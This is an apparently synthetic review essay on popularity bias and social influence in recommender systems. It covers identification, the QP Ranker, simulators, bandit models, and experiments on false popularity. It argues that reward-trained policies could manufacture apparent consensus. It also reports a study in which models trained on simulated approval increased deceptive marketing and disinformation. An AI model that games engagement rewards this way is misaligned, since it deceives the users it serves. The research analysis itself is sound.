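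To tell popularity apart from quality, the ranker needs information about users that predicts how strongly they respond to popularity. Tennenholtz and colleagues assume that the ranker knows the relevant features of each user and slate and has to learn only how much each feature matters. They also assume that the features behind quality and those behind popularity are not perfectly correlated. A number ρ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly they are correlated. It is 0.9 in the example with two kinds of user, and learning becomes impossible in general if it reaches 1.

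Position bias raises a similar problem that is easier to solve. In a common model of clicks, one number represents an item's relevance and another represents the effect of its position. If each item always appears in the same position, a developer can add any amount to a position's effect and subtract it from the relevance of the items there without changing any predicted click. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that relevance and position effects can be separated if enough items appear in more than one position, or if similar items appear in different positions.

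Popularity is much harder to vary on purpose than an item's position, because a website can swap two items but cannot give a new song a million genuine downloads or take them away from an old one.

### The QP Ranker

Tennenholtz and colleagues use the differences between users in an algorithm called the QP Ranker, short for quality and popularity. For each visitor, the ranker follows these steps:

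1. It observes the user's features.
2. It estimates which effects of the features on quality and on the popularity ceilings best explain the choices it has kept on record.
3. It scores each possible slate by the expected quality of the user's choice, assuming that every item has reached its ceiling. It then adds a bonus, which is larger when its records say little about similar users and slates.
4. It shows the slate with the highest score and observes the choice.
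5. It keeps the choice on record only if every item on the slate already had enough selections to be at its ceiling.

The bonus makes the ranker explore. An item with a poor estimate based on little evidence may still appear on a slate, because it could turn out to be good. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Step 5 is unusual because it discards early clicks, which were the only informative ones in the two-item example. The ranker does this because it has no model of how popularity grows before it reaches the ceiling, and relies on differences between users instead. The published threshold is also very cautious. With a slate of five, a catalogue of 100 items, ceilings of at most 1, at least 0.05 added by each selection and a 5 percent chance of error, the formula requires about 6,100 selections of every item on the slate, although 20 would be enough to reach the ceiling.

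Treating every item as if it were at its ceiling does little harm in the long run. A ranker that did this and was given all the qualities in advance would fall behind the best possible policy by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the size of the catalogue but not on the number of visitors.

The QP Ranker has to learn the qualities, and its regret grows roughly in proportion to the square root of time. If the number of visitors rises from 10,000 to a million, the bound on total regret rises about tenfold, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound on the average loss per visitor falls by about 90 percent. The bound also contains the factor 1/√(1 − ρ), which is about 3 when ρ is 0.9 and 10 when it is 0.99.

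In simulations, Tennenholtz and colleagues compared the QP Ranker with two simplified versions, a greedy one with no exploration bonus and one that ignored popularity. Both had higher regret than the full QP Ranker. The version that ignored popularity also tended to rank low-quality items higher, and users then selected them more often. The full QP Ranker's regret increased strongly as the popularity ceilings rose.

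These simulations favour the QP Ranker because the simulated users followed the choice model it assumes. The ranker also used the exact effect of each position, which a real developer would have to estimate.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar limit for ratings in *Contextual Bandit with Herding Effects*. They model a rating as a weighted average of an item's past rating and the user's own opinion, plus random noise. Their algorithm has to estimate the weight that users give to past ratings, and its regret grows in proportion to time if it cannot make that estimate increasingly precise.

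*Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* (2024) gives an extreme example in which users base their ratings entirely on earlier ones. A product that deserves 4.36 stars but whose first rating is 1 star keeps an average of 1 no matter how many people rate it.

### Fitting choice models to a shop's log

Hazrati and Ricci had better data than most developers because their log recorded which items customers saw as well as which they clicked. The log came from an online shop selling sports and health products, and covered 250,000 recommendation requests from 935 customers, with 5,600 items. Each request returned a list of 12 recommendations, and customers clicked nothing in about 95 percent of the lists.

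They fitted two choice models, a logit and CatBoost (a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees). Both used the same features, including price, brand, position on the list, and popularity over the past 1, 5, 10 and 30 days. Each model then simulated five months of choices from the lists the shop had actually shown. At the end of each month, the researchers retrained each model with its own simulated choices added to the data.

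| Measure | Logit | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in predicting single choices | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Error in the Gini coefficient | 0.007 | 0.082 |
| Error in the share of the catalogue chosen | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Error in the average list position of chosen items | 0.57 | 2.22 |

CatBoost predicted single choices better than the logit, but it concentrated them on too few items, and those items were too popular. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two models turned probabilities into choices. The logit drew each choice at random using its predicted probabilities, while CatBoost, if it predicted any click, always picked the item with the highest predicted probability.

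If every customer has a 60 percent chance of choosing a popular shoe and a 40 percent chance of choosing one other shoe, a model that always picks the popular shoe is right 60 percent of the time. A model that picks at random with the correct probabilities is right only 52 percent of the time, but the first model predicts that the popular shoe gets every sale. CatBoost might reproduce the spread of sales much better if it, too, picked at random according to probabilities.

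If a simulated user always picks the most likely item, choices will be too concentrated even when the popularity term is correct. A developer who calibrates the simulator by weakening that term to match the spread of real choices will underestimate how users respond to a change in the popularity count. Drawing each choice at random according to the items' predicted probabilities avoids this error.

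Even a close match to the spread does not show that the popularity term is right. Hazrati and Ricci knew what each list contained, so their models would not treat an item that customers rarely saw as one they disliked. But an item's sales over the past month may also reflect its quality, the season or an advertising campaign. The popularity features came from the shop's records, and customers may not have seen those numbers, so the features' effect in the model may not be social influence.

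The test also used lists from the shop's existing recommenders. Hazrati and Ricci leave open whether a model fitted under one recommender would still work under another. A developer who trains a new policy on the simulated users has to assume that the model would.

Manski recommends reporting the full range of values that fit the data under weak assumptions, instead of making strong assumptions to get a single number. A developer could do the same with a popularity term by testing a policy on simulated users at every strength of the term that fits the log. If the policy does well only when the term is strong, the log is not enough evidence for using the policy.

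### Logs, randomised displays and parallel worlds

Separating popularity from quality is much easier if a researcher can change what people see. In the two-item example, the website could hide the counts from a random tenth of visitors. These visitors would click the better item 55 percent of the time and the worse one 45 percent, and showing each item to about 400 of them would usually be enough to detect the difference. Hiding the counts from only some visitors creates the variation between users that the QP Ranker otherwise has to find. The method works only if popularity influences people through the displayed count, because hiding the count does not change what they have heard from friends.

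The restaurant experiment in Beijing used this approach, putting plaques that named the best-selling dishes on some tables and not others. According to Duke University's news site, Duke Today (2009), the researchers also recorded customers' choices for a week before putting out any plaques, so they could compare demand for the same dishes before and after, as well as between tables.

*How Does Popularity Information Affect Choices?* (Tucker and Zhang, 2011) reports an experiment that also helps to separate the effect of the count from that of position. A website listing wedding businesses ranked bridal shops by past clicks and displayed the number of clicks. It ranked caterers by past clicks without displaying the number, the condition that MusicLab lacked. Florists stayed in alphabetical order with no counts.

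The site randomly assigned each of these formats to one whole category, so a difference between bridal shops and caterers could also come from how people shop for dresses and food. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing clicks during the two-month test with clicks in the two months before it.

Tucker and Zhang found that the same count can have different effects on different items. When the site displayed counts, businesses in small towns got more visits than equally popular ones in large towns. They argue that a business with a small natural market must be good to attract so many clicks. A popularity term that depends only on the count would not reproduce this difference.

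Showing or hiding true counts measures the effect of items' current counts. It does not show what would happen if a mediocre item had the count of a hit, unless the researcher assumes that a high count would affect both items equally. Parallel worlds provide better evidence because the same item can become popular in one world and not in another. In MusicLab, some songs did far better in one influence world than in another, and their quality cannot explain the difference.

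Manski anticipated this advantage in theory. If social influence allows a group to end up in more than one stable state, groups with the same characteristics can behave differently, which makes the influence easier to detect.

| Evidence | What it can identify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Click log | How choices are spread under the current policy; position bias, if items change places | How much of an item's success comes from its popularity |
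| Randomly shown or hidden counts | The effect of displaying an item's current count | The effect of a very different count; long-run effects |
| Parallel worlds with an independent world | How items do without influence; how far early luck changes the outcome | The separate effects of count and position, if the list is sorted by popularity |

Parallel worlds are also the only method here that directly shows how unpredictable success is, since a log or a single randomised display follows just one history. They are hard to create on a real platform because each world needs enough users to build up its own counts, and people in different worlds may still talk to one another or see the same advertising.

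## Why would a policy trained on such users manufacture apparent consensus?

A developer who cannot measure the popularity term still has to give it some value, and a policy trained on the simulated users will adapt to that value. If those users prefer items that others have chosen, a recommendation may earn a click now, and that click raises the item's count, which makes later clicks more likely. A policy rewarded for total clicks can therefore learn to raise an item's count to get more clicks later. The result can be apparent consensus, an impression of wide agreement that independent choices would not have produced. This can happen even if the policy has no concept of consensus, because training favours whatever earned more clicks.

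### A count is worth building up

Suppose two items are equally good, and a policy shows one item to each of two visitors. If earlier visitors have accepted an item n times, the next visitor accepts it with probability σ(n):

σ(n) = 1 / (1 + exp(−n))

This is the softmax for a single item against choosing nothing. It gives 50 percent for an item that nobody has accepted and 73 percent for an item with one acceptance.

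A policy that shows two visitors different items gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 clicks on average. If it shows both the same item, the first visitor still accepts half the time. The second accepts 73 percent of the time if the first did and 50 percent otherwise, which averages 61.6 percent and brings the total to about 1.12 clicks. The extra 0.12 comes entirely from the count, and neither visitor gets a better item.

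The advantage grows with the number of visitors. Over 100 visits, showing everyone the same item earns about 98 clicks, spreading the visits evenly over ten items earns about 84, and showing every visitor a different item earns 50. The example greatly exaggerates social influence, since five acceptances make the next one more than 99 percent likely. It therefore shows the direction of the incentive but can't be used to estimate its size in a real market.

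A policy can learn this strategy without planning ahead. Users are more likely to immediately click the item with the higher count, so a policy that optimizes only for the next click will recommend an item again as soon as someone has accepted it.

### When one hit beats two tastes

If people have different tastes, making one item a hit means showing some of them an item they like less. Suppose half of all visitors prefer item A and half prefer item B. An item has a utility of 0.5 for visitors who prefer it and −0.5 for the others, plus J times its share of all acceptances so far. Choosing nothing has a utility of 0. A personalised policy shows each visitor the item they prefer, so each item keeps half of the acceptances. If the policy shows everyone A instead, A's share approaches 100 percent.

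| Long-run chance of a click | J = 0 | J = 1 | J = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each visitor sees their preferred item | 62.2% | 73.1% | 81.8% |
| Everyone sees A | 50.0% | 72.0% | 87.1% |

When J is 1, the personalised item has a utility of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for every visitor, which gives a click rate of 73.1 percent. If everyone sees A, its utility is 1.5 for those who prefer it and 0.5 for the rest, and their click rates of 81.8 and 62.2 percent average 72.0 percent. Personalising therefore gets more clicks when J is 1, but showing everyone A gets more when J is 2. Above a J of about 1.1, the policy gets more clicks by showing everyone A, although half its visitors prefer the other item.

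The average match between visitors and the items they see falls from 0.5 to 0. If people benefit only from the match, the average benefit per visit at J = 2 falls from 0.41 to 0.03, while the click rate rises by 5 percentage points.

This strategy loses clicks at first. Suppose J is 2 and each item starts with 50 acceptances. Showing everyone A immediately lowers the click rate from 82 to 72 percent. As A's share grows, the rate recovers, and it overtakes the personalised rate when A has about 79 percent of the market. Ignoring chance variation, the policy makes up for its lost clicks after about 500 visitors. It would therefore get more clicks by personalising over 200 visitors, but more by building the hit over several thousand. Building the hit is worthwhile here only because the policy plans ahead, which is a common reason for using reinforcement learning.

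If training adds up only the clicks within one user's session, it doesn't reward the policy for its effect on later users, so the policy has no incentive to accept the initial loss. But it may still stop recommending B to the minority who prefer it. With J at 2, once A's market share passes 75 percent, even visitors who prefer B are more likely to click A immediately. If 80 percent of visitors prefer A, personalised recommendations alone will push A's share past 75 percent, and the policy will then show A to everyone.

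A similar switch appears when a seller chooses prices. *Optimal pricing for a multinomial logit choice model with network effects* (2016) studies customers whose utility from a product depends on how many people consume it. If the products are identical and this effect is weak, the seller earns most by charging the same price for all of them. If the effect is strong, the seller earns most by setting a low price for one product, to boost its sales, and a single high price for all the others. A recommender can boost one item in a similar way by giving it more exposure.

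### Why a ceiling weakens the incentive

The long-run incentive to protect a popular item is weaker if further acceptances stop adding to an item's utility beyond a certain count. Suppose each acceptance adds 1 to an item's utility, as in the two-visitor example. An old item has ten acceptances and a utility of 0 before they are counted, and a better item arrives with no acceptances and a utility of 1.

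Without a ceiling, visitors accept the old item more than 99.99 percent of the time and the new one 73 percent of the time. The old item's click rate has almost no room for improvement, so a policy that switched to the new item would never, on average, recover the clicks it lost.

Now suppose popularity can add at most 2. Visitors accept the old item 88 percent of the time. They accept the new item 73 percent of the time at first, 88 percent after one acceptance and 95 percent after two. Switching makes up for its early losses after about six visitors, so the policy can earn more reward by replacing the old hit with a better item.

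In the earlier result by Tennenholtz and colleagues, a ranker with known qualities loses only a fixed amount by treating every item as if it were at its ceiling. A similar limit applies to clicks. With a fixed catalogue, each item needs only a limited number of acceptances to reach its ceiling, so the total gain from managing the transition is also limited, and the average gain per visitor shrinks towards zero. The incentive to manufacture consensus can return if a steady supply of new items gives the policy new counts to build up, or if a worse item has a high enough ceiling to keep a higher click rate permanently.

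A limit on the effect of market share works differently from a limit on the effect of acceptance counts, because every item can reach a ceiling of 20 acceptances but two items cannot both have 100 percent of the market. In the example with two tastes, popularity never adds more than J to an item's utility, yet concentrating on A has a permanent advantage because every acceptance of B reduces A's share. A developer choosing between a capped count and market share may not realise that the choice can determine whether the policy has a lasting reason to concentrate.

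Diminishing returns can also remove the reason to favour one product. In *Pricing under a multinomial logit model with non linear network effects*, popularity adds r times the logarithm of past purchases to a product's utility, with r between 0 and 1. For any such r, a seller who controls all the prices does best to charge the same for identical products. Once r is large enough, revenue still rises with the strength of influence, because fewer customers leave without buying.

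### Choosing an order that maximises downloads

*The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* shows why a seller who chooses the order of a list can profit from displaying popularity. It uses the MusicLab model, where the count affects only which songs people try. Its policy, called the performance ranking, recalculates the order as downloads accumulate. Each time, it picks the order that maximises the expected downloads from the next play:

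expected downloads = sum of P(try i) × qᵢ over all songs i

Here qᵢ is song i's quality. Suppose half the people who try song A download it, and a tenth of those who try song B download it. B's title and download count give it twice A's weight in the trying step, and the top position is twice as visible as the second. Sorting by downloads puts B first. B then gets 80 percent of plays, and 18 percent of plays lead to a download. The performance ranking puts A first. Each song then gets half the plays, and 30 percent of plays lead to a download.

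The paper proves that expected downloads per play never fall over time under this policy. This rate is the songs' average quality, weighted by how likely people are to try each song. A new download gives its song more weight, which raises the average if the song is better than average and lowers it if worse. Plays of better songs lead to downloads more often, and the performance ranking puts above-average songs in more visible positions, so on average the rises at least offset the falls.

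If a market hides its download counts, expected downloads for a given ranking stay constant. If it shows them and uses the performance ranking, expected downloads start at the same level and can only rise. The seller therefore does at least as well by showing the counts as with any policy that hides them.

Most of the gain comes from what the paper calls "blockbusters". In its simulations of 20,000 plays of 50 songs, when appeal was unrelated to quality, the best song got about ten times as many downloads as the others, and inequality was greater than when the list was sorted by downloads. When the best songs had the least appealing titles, one of the four best became the hit, but which one varied between runs. The proof assumes that the seller knows the songs' qualities, but the simulated policy had to estimate them, starting from ten trial plays of each song. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural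 Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2018) found that estimates of quality improved faster under the performance ranking than when songs were sorted by downloads or ordered at random.

In this model, the policy gains by leading people to songs they are more likely to want. It concentrates demand, but a high count cannot make anyone download a song they dislike. In the two-item examples, however, the count directly raises the chance of acceptance, so the policy can gain even when the two items are equally good or the one it promotes is a worse match. The 2015 paper notes that its results also hold if each download makes a song seem better to later listeners. Some of the seller's gain could then come from influence alone, and the number of downloads would not show how much.

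### Steering a population towards one item

Researchers have also studied this incentive as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and learns only from the rewards it receives. For a recommender, each arm is an item it could show.

In Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, success with an item affects who arrives next. A user who does not prefer the item on display gives no reward. The chance that the next user prefers item i is:

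P(next user prefers i) = (Sᵢ + θᵢ)^α / (sum of (Sⱼ + θⱼ)^α over all items j)

Sᵢ is the item's total reward so far, θᵢ is its initial popularity, and α is the strength of the feedback. If two items each have an initial popularity of 1, α is 1, and the platform always shows the better item, half of the users prefer that item at first. The share rises to 91 percent after nine rewards and 99 percent after 98.

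A platform can create apparent consensus without changing anyone's mind. It attracts more people who like an item, while those who prefer something else become a smaller share of the audience. Eventually almost every visitor is satisfied, so a measure based on current visitors would miss the people who no longer come.

Rewards shape the future audience, so early mistakes can do lasting harm. A standard algorithm called UCB scores each item by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. Shah and colleagues prove that it has some chance of never earning a reward from the best item. If the first few users who see the best item happen to prefer another, the best item's score falls, while rewards for the other items attract more users who like those items.

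Their alternative, Balanced Exploration, keeps showing the item with the fewest rewards until every item has enough rewards. It then commits to the item that reached that threshold in the fewest showings. When α is 1, its regret grows only slightly faster than the square of the logarithm of time, while UCB's grows in proportion to time.

Shah and colleagues describe the last stage as "purposefully shifting the arrivals to a profit-maximizing population". They add that this may work less well in practice if users eventually forget past successes or if some are put off by what others like.

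A platform that cannot decide what people choose may have to pay for an item's early popularity. In Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences*, users choose for themselves, usually favouring items that have earned more rewards, and the platform can offer a payment for choosing a particular item. Their policies have three phases:

1. The platform pays users to try all the items until it can identify the best one with high confidence.
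2. It pays users to choose that item until the item has produced at least half of all rewards.
3. It stops paying and lets popularity sustain the item.

The third phase depends on strong feedback. If a user's chance of choosing an item grows with its past rewards to the power α, then α must be above 1, the same range in which an item with an early lead can take over the market. Each payment must also attract users more strongly than all the items' accumulated popularity combined. Under these conditions, both the total payment and the regret grow only logarithmically with the number of users.

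In one simulation, the better item earned a reward 50 percent of the time and the worse one 30 percent, but the worse item started with a popularity of 100 and the better one with 1. With α at 1.5, the first user would have chosen the better item only about once in 1,000 times without a payment. Zhou and colleagues found that when the platform paid users only while it was identifying the better item, regret still grew in proportion to time, as it did with no payments. Regret grew slowly only when the platform kept paying until the better item dominated. A recommender can similarly make an item popular by showing it to more users, giving up some early clicks instead of paying anyone.

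In these bandit models, the platform promotes the item that earns the most. *Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) instead gives the algorithm the explicit goal of increasing the share of people who favour an item chosen in advance. A like moves the population towards the recommended item, and a dislike moves it towards the rival.

The best policy sometimes shows the rival instead of the promoted item. Suppose people who favour the rival would like the promoted item 30 percent of the time and the rival 60 percent of the time. Showing them the promoted item helps it 30 percent of the time, but showing them the rival helps it 40 percent of the time, because that is how often they would not like the rival. Someone who checked only whether the policy showed the promoted item unusually often could miss this strategy.

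Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, study a related model of opinions in which people give more weight to recommendations that fit their existing beliefs. Sending everyone the same recommendation can create two stable outcomes, so the result may depend on people's initial opinions.

### Three ways to make an item look popular

A platform can make an item look popular by steering real exposure, by choosing when and how to show true counts, or by showing false ones. Which of these a policy can learn depends on its action space, the set of actions the simulator allows.

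In a simulator like RECSIM, the policy chooses a slate of items to show each user. If the simulator updates the popularity counts from users' choices and always displays them correctly, the policy can influence the counts only through which items users see. The apparent consensus may still mislead users, because they cannot see how many people were offered an item or what else was available. A thousand acceptances mean less if the platform showed the item to everyone than if people found it for themselves.

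Outsiders can also influence exposure. *CoSimRec* (2026) simulates groups of coordinated bot accounts and measures when the content they push reaches other users. The bots manipulate what the algorithm shows, not how popular an item appears.

A policy can choose how to present counts only if its actions include display options. *Engineering Social Learning* (Küçükgül, Özer and Wang, 2019) uses a Groupon sale as its motivating example. With about ten hours left, the page displayed "1,250+ viewed today" in grey. Four hours later, the message was "Selling fast!" in red. Amazon's "Deal of the Day" displayed only the time remaining, while its subsidiary Woot disclosed the full sales history.

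Küçükgül and colleagues model a platform that sees every purchase and decides what to tell each new customer. As in cascade theory, each customer has a private signal of the product's value. The platform needs only three messages: a neutral one that leaves customers to follow their own signals, and a positive and a negative one that persuade them to buy or not to buy, whatever their signals.

In a simple version of the policy, the platform sends only neutral messages to a certain number of early customers, whose decisions provide independent evidence about the product. It then subtracts the number who did not buy from the number who did. If the difference is above a threshold, it sends all later customers a positive message; otherwise, it sends them a negative one. For a wide range of settings, this policy raised revenue by 20 to 80 percent compared with disclosing nothing or everything,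 and captured at least 90 percent of the highest possible revenue.

The published version, Küçükgül, Özer and Wang (2022), describes a trade-off between gathering information for later sales and making sales now. The model's customers are rational, so the positive message works only if it is right often enough to be worth following. Real people who see "Selling fast!" may not know what rule produced it.

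Partial disclosure can also protect users. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (2018) considers people who would all settle on a worse option if they saw every earlier rating. Showing each person only some of those ratings leads some people to try other options, and the paper proves that its policies eventually give people enough information to find the best one.

A policy can show false counts only if it can change the displayed number or write its own text. Text is easy for a developer to overlook. Even if the simulator keeps an accurate count, a language model that writes product descriptions can call an item "everyone's favourite". In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), for example, simulated merchants can add, keep or remove claims about a product, and its true attributes are separate from the ones they publish, so they can make false claims.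 The study does not involve purchase counts.

### When concentration is good for users

A hit created by a policy is not necessarily bad for people. In the example with two tastes, suppose people really enjoy an item more when others have chosen it, and the added enjoyment equals the full popularity bonus. When J is 2, showing everyone A raises the average benefit per visit from 1.23 to 1.77. Visitors who prefer A gain, and those who prefer B do exactly as well as before, because the added enjoyment from A's popularity makes up for the worse match.

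When J is 1, a shared hit still gives people slightly more benefit on average than personalising does (0.77 rather than 0.73), but it leaves visitors who prefer B worse off. It also lowers the click rate from 73.1 to 72.0 percent, so a policy rewarded for clicks would personalise despite the lower average benefit. Rewarding clicks can therefore lead to too little concentration as well as too much.

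People can also gain when the promoted item is better than it first appears. The simulation by Zhou and colleagues began with the worse item far ahead, and early payments gave the better one a chance. The performance ranking gives a similar chance to a good song with a dull title. Both policies create agreement that independent choices would not have produced, but they lead people to something better.

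If a policy is rewarded only for clicks, a click on a popular item earns it the same reward whether people enjoy sharing the item or it merely catches their attention.

### Has a trained policy done this?

So far, the evidence that a recommender trained on such users would manufacture apparent consensus is theoretical. The two-item examples are calculations, and the results on ranking, pricing and bandits are proofs and simulations of policies that researchers designed. A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study that trained a recommender on users who respond to popularity counts and then checked whether it raised an item's count to get more clicks later.

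*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) shows how much the choice of policy can matter, but it compares six strategies fixed in advance. Recommending popular content produced the most unequal exposure and left much of the catalogue unseen. The rule itself caused this outcome, and no policy learned it to earn more reward.

The closest recent work, *Steering the Herd* (2025), includes experiments in which language models simulate car buyers. The buyers see earlier buyers' decisions and a message from a planner. The planner is also a language model, and it earns money each time a buyer makes the decision it has been told to encourage. The experiments test whether messages can steer social learning, but the planner does not choose slates.

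In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. In a sales task, sales rose 6.3 percent while deceptive marketing rose 14.0 percent. In a social media task, engagement rose 7.5 percent while disinformation rose 188.6 percent. This happened even when the models were instructed to remain truthful. The deception was in the text, not in popularity counts, but the study shows that training on simulated approval can encourage misleading behaviour that nobody asked for.

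*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures what a claim of popularity might be worth to a seller. It varies a product's price against cues such as social proof to find the point at which an AI shopper is equally likely to choose either of two products. The larger the price difference a cue can offset, the more a seller could gain by inventing it.

A policy that learned to build up counts in simulation would benefit from doing so with real people only if they also responded to popularity. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) varied whether people browsing a social media feed could see each post's upvotes and number of comments. The estimated effect was a 14 percent increase in the odds of selecting a post, but the plausible range ran from a 23 percent decrease to a 63 percent increase. The experiment does not rule out a moderate effect, but it gives a developer little reason to assume a strong one.

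Assuming too strong an effect can substantially reduce the real click rate. In the example with two tastes, a policy trained with J at 2 would learn to show everyone A, with a predicted click rate of 87 percent. If real people ignored market share, the actual rate would be 50 percent, compared with 62 percent for personalised recommendations.

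## Does false popularity last among real people?

If a recommendation policy has learned from simulated users to build up popularity counts, this strategy will work on real people only while they keep following those counts. Several experiments have tested whether they do by giving people false or arbitrary information about what others chose. This information usually influences people's choices at first, but they tend to reverse its effect if they can still see the alternatives and judge them for themselves.

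### Turning the chart upside down

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, returned to the MusicLab market with 12,207 participants and falsified its download counts. In two worlds, visitors at first saw 48 songs ranked from most to least popular, with their true counts. The researchers then swapped the positions and counts of the first and 48th songs, the second and 47th, and so on. They ran other worlds for comparison, including an independent one.

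For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the market did not settle into the inverted order. Popularity matched appeal less closely than it otherwise would have, and people downloaded fewer songs in total.

The two-step choice model predicts that a misleading count will lower total downloads, as happened here, whereas in the one-step model the total can rise. The experiment therefore supports the two-step model, at least for music that people can hear before downloading.

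Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the 24 pairs of songs that had changed places. In 20 pairs, the swap favoured the song that had done worse in the independent world. In all 20, the worse song's share of later downloads was smaller than its share of the false counts. Among the second half of participants, the best song got 75 downloads to the worst song's 74 in one world, and 99 to 58 in the other. The best song therefore recovered from the bottom of the list, but its near-tie with the worst song in the first world is still a large distortion.

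The two analyses seem to conflict because they measure different things. Suppose a weak song would normally get 10 percent of the downloads in its pair. After the swap, it has 90 percent of the pair's displayed count and gets 40 percent of the next downloads. The false count has quadrupled the song's share of new downloads, which makes it a partly self-fulfilling prophecy. But 40 percent is less than 90 percent, so the song's lead shrinks as new downloads come in.

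### How strong must the influence be?

Van de Rijt judges whether a false lead can last by the criterion that determines the winner in an urn model. The lead lasts only if the item's share of new choices is at least as large as its share of past choices.

In an example from the article, 15 percent of people would choose option A over option B on their own, but 95 percent of the first people happen to choose A. If later people go halfway between their own preferences and the crowd's, 55 percent of them choose A. Once this second group is as large as the first, A's overall share has fallen to 75 percent, so the next people choose it only 45 percent of the time.

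More generally, let w be the weight people give to popularity:

P(choose A) = w × (A's share so far) + (1 − w) × 15%

For any w below 1, this chance stays below A's share until the share falls to 15 percent. A's false popularity is therefore certain to fade in the long run, but it can fade very slowly. If 100 people produced the false start, A loses its majority after about 420 more choices when w is 0.5 and about 6,100 when w is 0.8.

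Van de Rijt applied the test to several earlier experiments, including these:

| Task | Favoured option | Its share in the signal | Its share of later choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the length of a line | A wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| The same, after one person answers correctly | A wrong answer | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guess which urn a ball came from | The wrong urn | About 90% | 77% |
| Sign a petition | The one with over a million signatures | 99% | 52% |
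| Rate two samples of the same wine | One of the samples | 100% | 66% |
| Rate a plain wine and one with added vinegar | The wine with vinegar | 88% | 17% |

The urn experiment reproduced the conditions of cascade theory and paid participants for correct guesses. After several identical guesses by others, participants should have ignored their own ball and copied them. Many trusted their own ball anyway, which cost them money but gave later participants better information.

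Most of these signals were close to unanimous, which makes the test easy to pass. If everyone so far has chosen A, a single dissenter shrinks its lead. In the logit model with J at 3, a share of 100 percent would also shrink, but only to about 93 percent, where it would stay. To rule out a lasting lead like this, an experiment has to continue until the shares settle.

### Following a false lead to the end

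Van de Rijt therefore ran a longer experiment with 5,068 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They answered seven two-option questions on subjects such as music, wallpaper and environmental proposals. When people saw no counts of earlier choices, 31 to 41 percent chose the less popular option, A. In the main condition, 3,457 people saw counts that started with 100 to 138 invented choices for A and 7 to 9 for B.

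The first 100 people chose A about half the time. As real choices accumulated, A's lead shrank, and B eventually overtook it on all seven questions.

Averaged over the questions, 38.8 percent of the people who saw these counts chose A, compared with 36.9 percent of those who saw none. That is about 60 extra choices per question, fewer than the 100 or more invented choices that produced them. This estimate is rough because only 529 people saw no counts.

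The outcome changed when popularity also controlled what people could choose. For each of another 550 people, the site randomly picked two earlier participants, real or invented, and offered only the options those two had chosen. If both had chosen A, the site automatically recorded another choice of A. Because A started at 93 percent, this would happen to about 86 percent of the first arrivals. On two of the seven questions, A's false lead became permanent.

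A little algebra shows why. If A's share is x, and people who see both options choose A with probability a, the chance that the next choice is A is:

x² + 2x(1 − x)a

This is greater than x whenever a is above one half. When everyone sees both options, a false lead of 93 percent lasts only if at least 93 percent of people keep choosing A. If exposure follows popularity instead, the lead can last with only a bare majority of those who see both choosing A. On the two questions where A took over, 54 and 55 percent of those who saw both chose it.

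Similarly, users who are willing to correct a false popularity count have little chance to do so if a recommender shows mainly popular items and never shows them the better item.

### Correction in the original MusicLab worlds

Early luck can also produce a misleading lead without anyone falsifying the counts. In a 2019 article, Van de Rijt tested whether such leads were corrected over time in the original MusicLab experiments. He split each influence world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, then compared the song ranking in each half with the ranking in the independent world.

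Hashemi and colleagues repeated the test with people to compare them with language models. In 15 of the 16 influence worlds, people's rankings moved towards the independent ranking. The mean rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, rose from 0.633 to 0.773 in the grid experiment and from 0.575 to 0.660 in the list experiment. Crowds of language models corrected false popularity much less consistently.

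Even if people ignored the counts, the correlation would not be perfect, because a limited number of downloads leaves some noise in the ranking. Van de Rijt estimated the correlation expected in that case by sampling from the independent world, and got 0.79 for the later half of the grid experiment and 0.75 for the list. Compared with these estimates, correction was almost complete in the grid but not in the list, where early leaders also held the best positions.

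Van de Rijt suggests that the counts helped later visitors find good songs. The first visitors faced 48 unknown songs and missed many of the good ones, while later visitors could start with songs that others had already tried and liked.

This is consistent with MusicLab's finding that success was unpredictable. The same song could come first in two worlds with 10 percent of downloads in one and 25 percent in the other, so predicting its rank would not be enough to predict its market share. A policy that earns a reward for each click would gain from a larger share even if the song's rank stayed the same.

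### Planted donations, likes and votes

Field experiments show how people respond when they don't know they are taking part in a study. Van de Rijt describes two that he and his colleagues published in 2014. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, they chose projects that had no donations and randomly gave each one zero, one or four donations. Projects with four planted donations later received 8.16 times as many donations as those with none. They received 1.91 times as many as those with one, but that difference was not statistically significant. The planted donations had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goals.

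On Epinions, a product review site, the researchers planted positive ratings on good reviews in the same way. Reviews with four planted ratings later received 1.19 times as many positive ratings as those with none, and 0.91 times as many as those with one. On both sites, the first planted signal seems to have produced most of the effect. This fits a popularity term that levels off early better than one that keeps growing.

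*Culling the Herd* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues, 2016) tested false popularity among paying customers. For 24 weeks in 2012, a telecommunications company's video-on-demand menu listed, in order, the 15 films with the highest number of recent likes. In some weeks, the company randomly swapped films along with their like counts. Rentals cost between $1.30 and $5.20, and 22,043 subscribers rented from the menu.

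Moving a film up one place increased its weekly rentals by about 4 percent. But compared with films that belonged in the same places, promoted films got 16 percent fewer rentals and 33 percent fewer likes, while demoted films got 28 percent more rentals and 30 percent more likes. If the higher of two places normally brings twice as many new likes as the lower one, then with these averages two swapped films would get about the same number of new likes, and the false lead would shrink.

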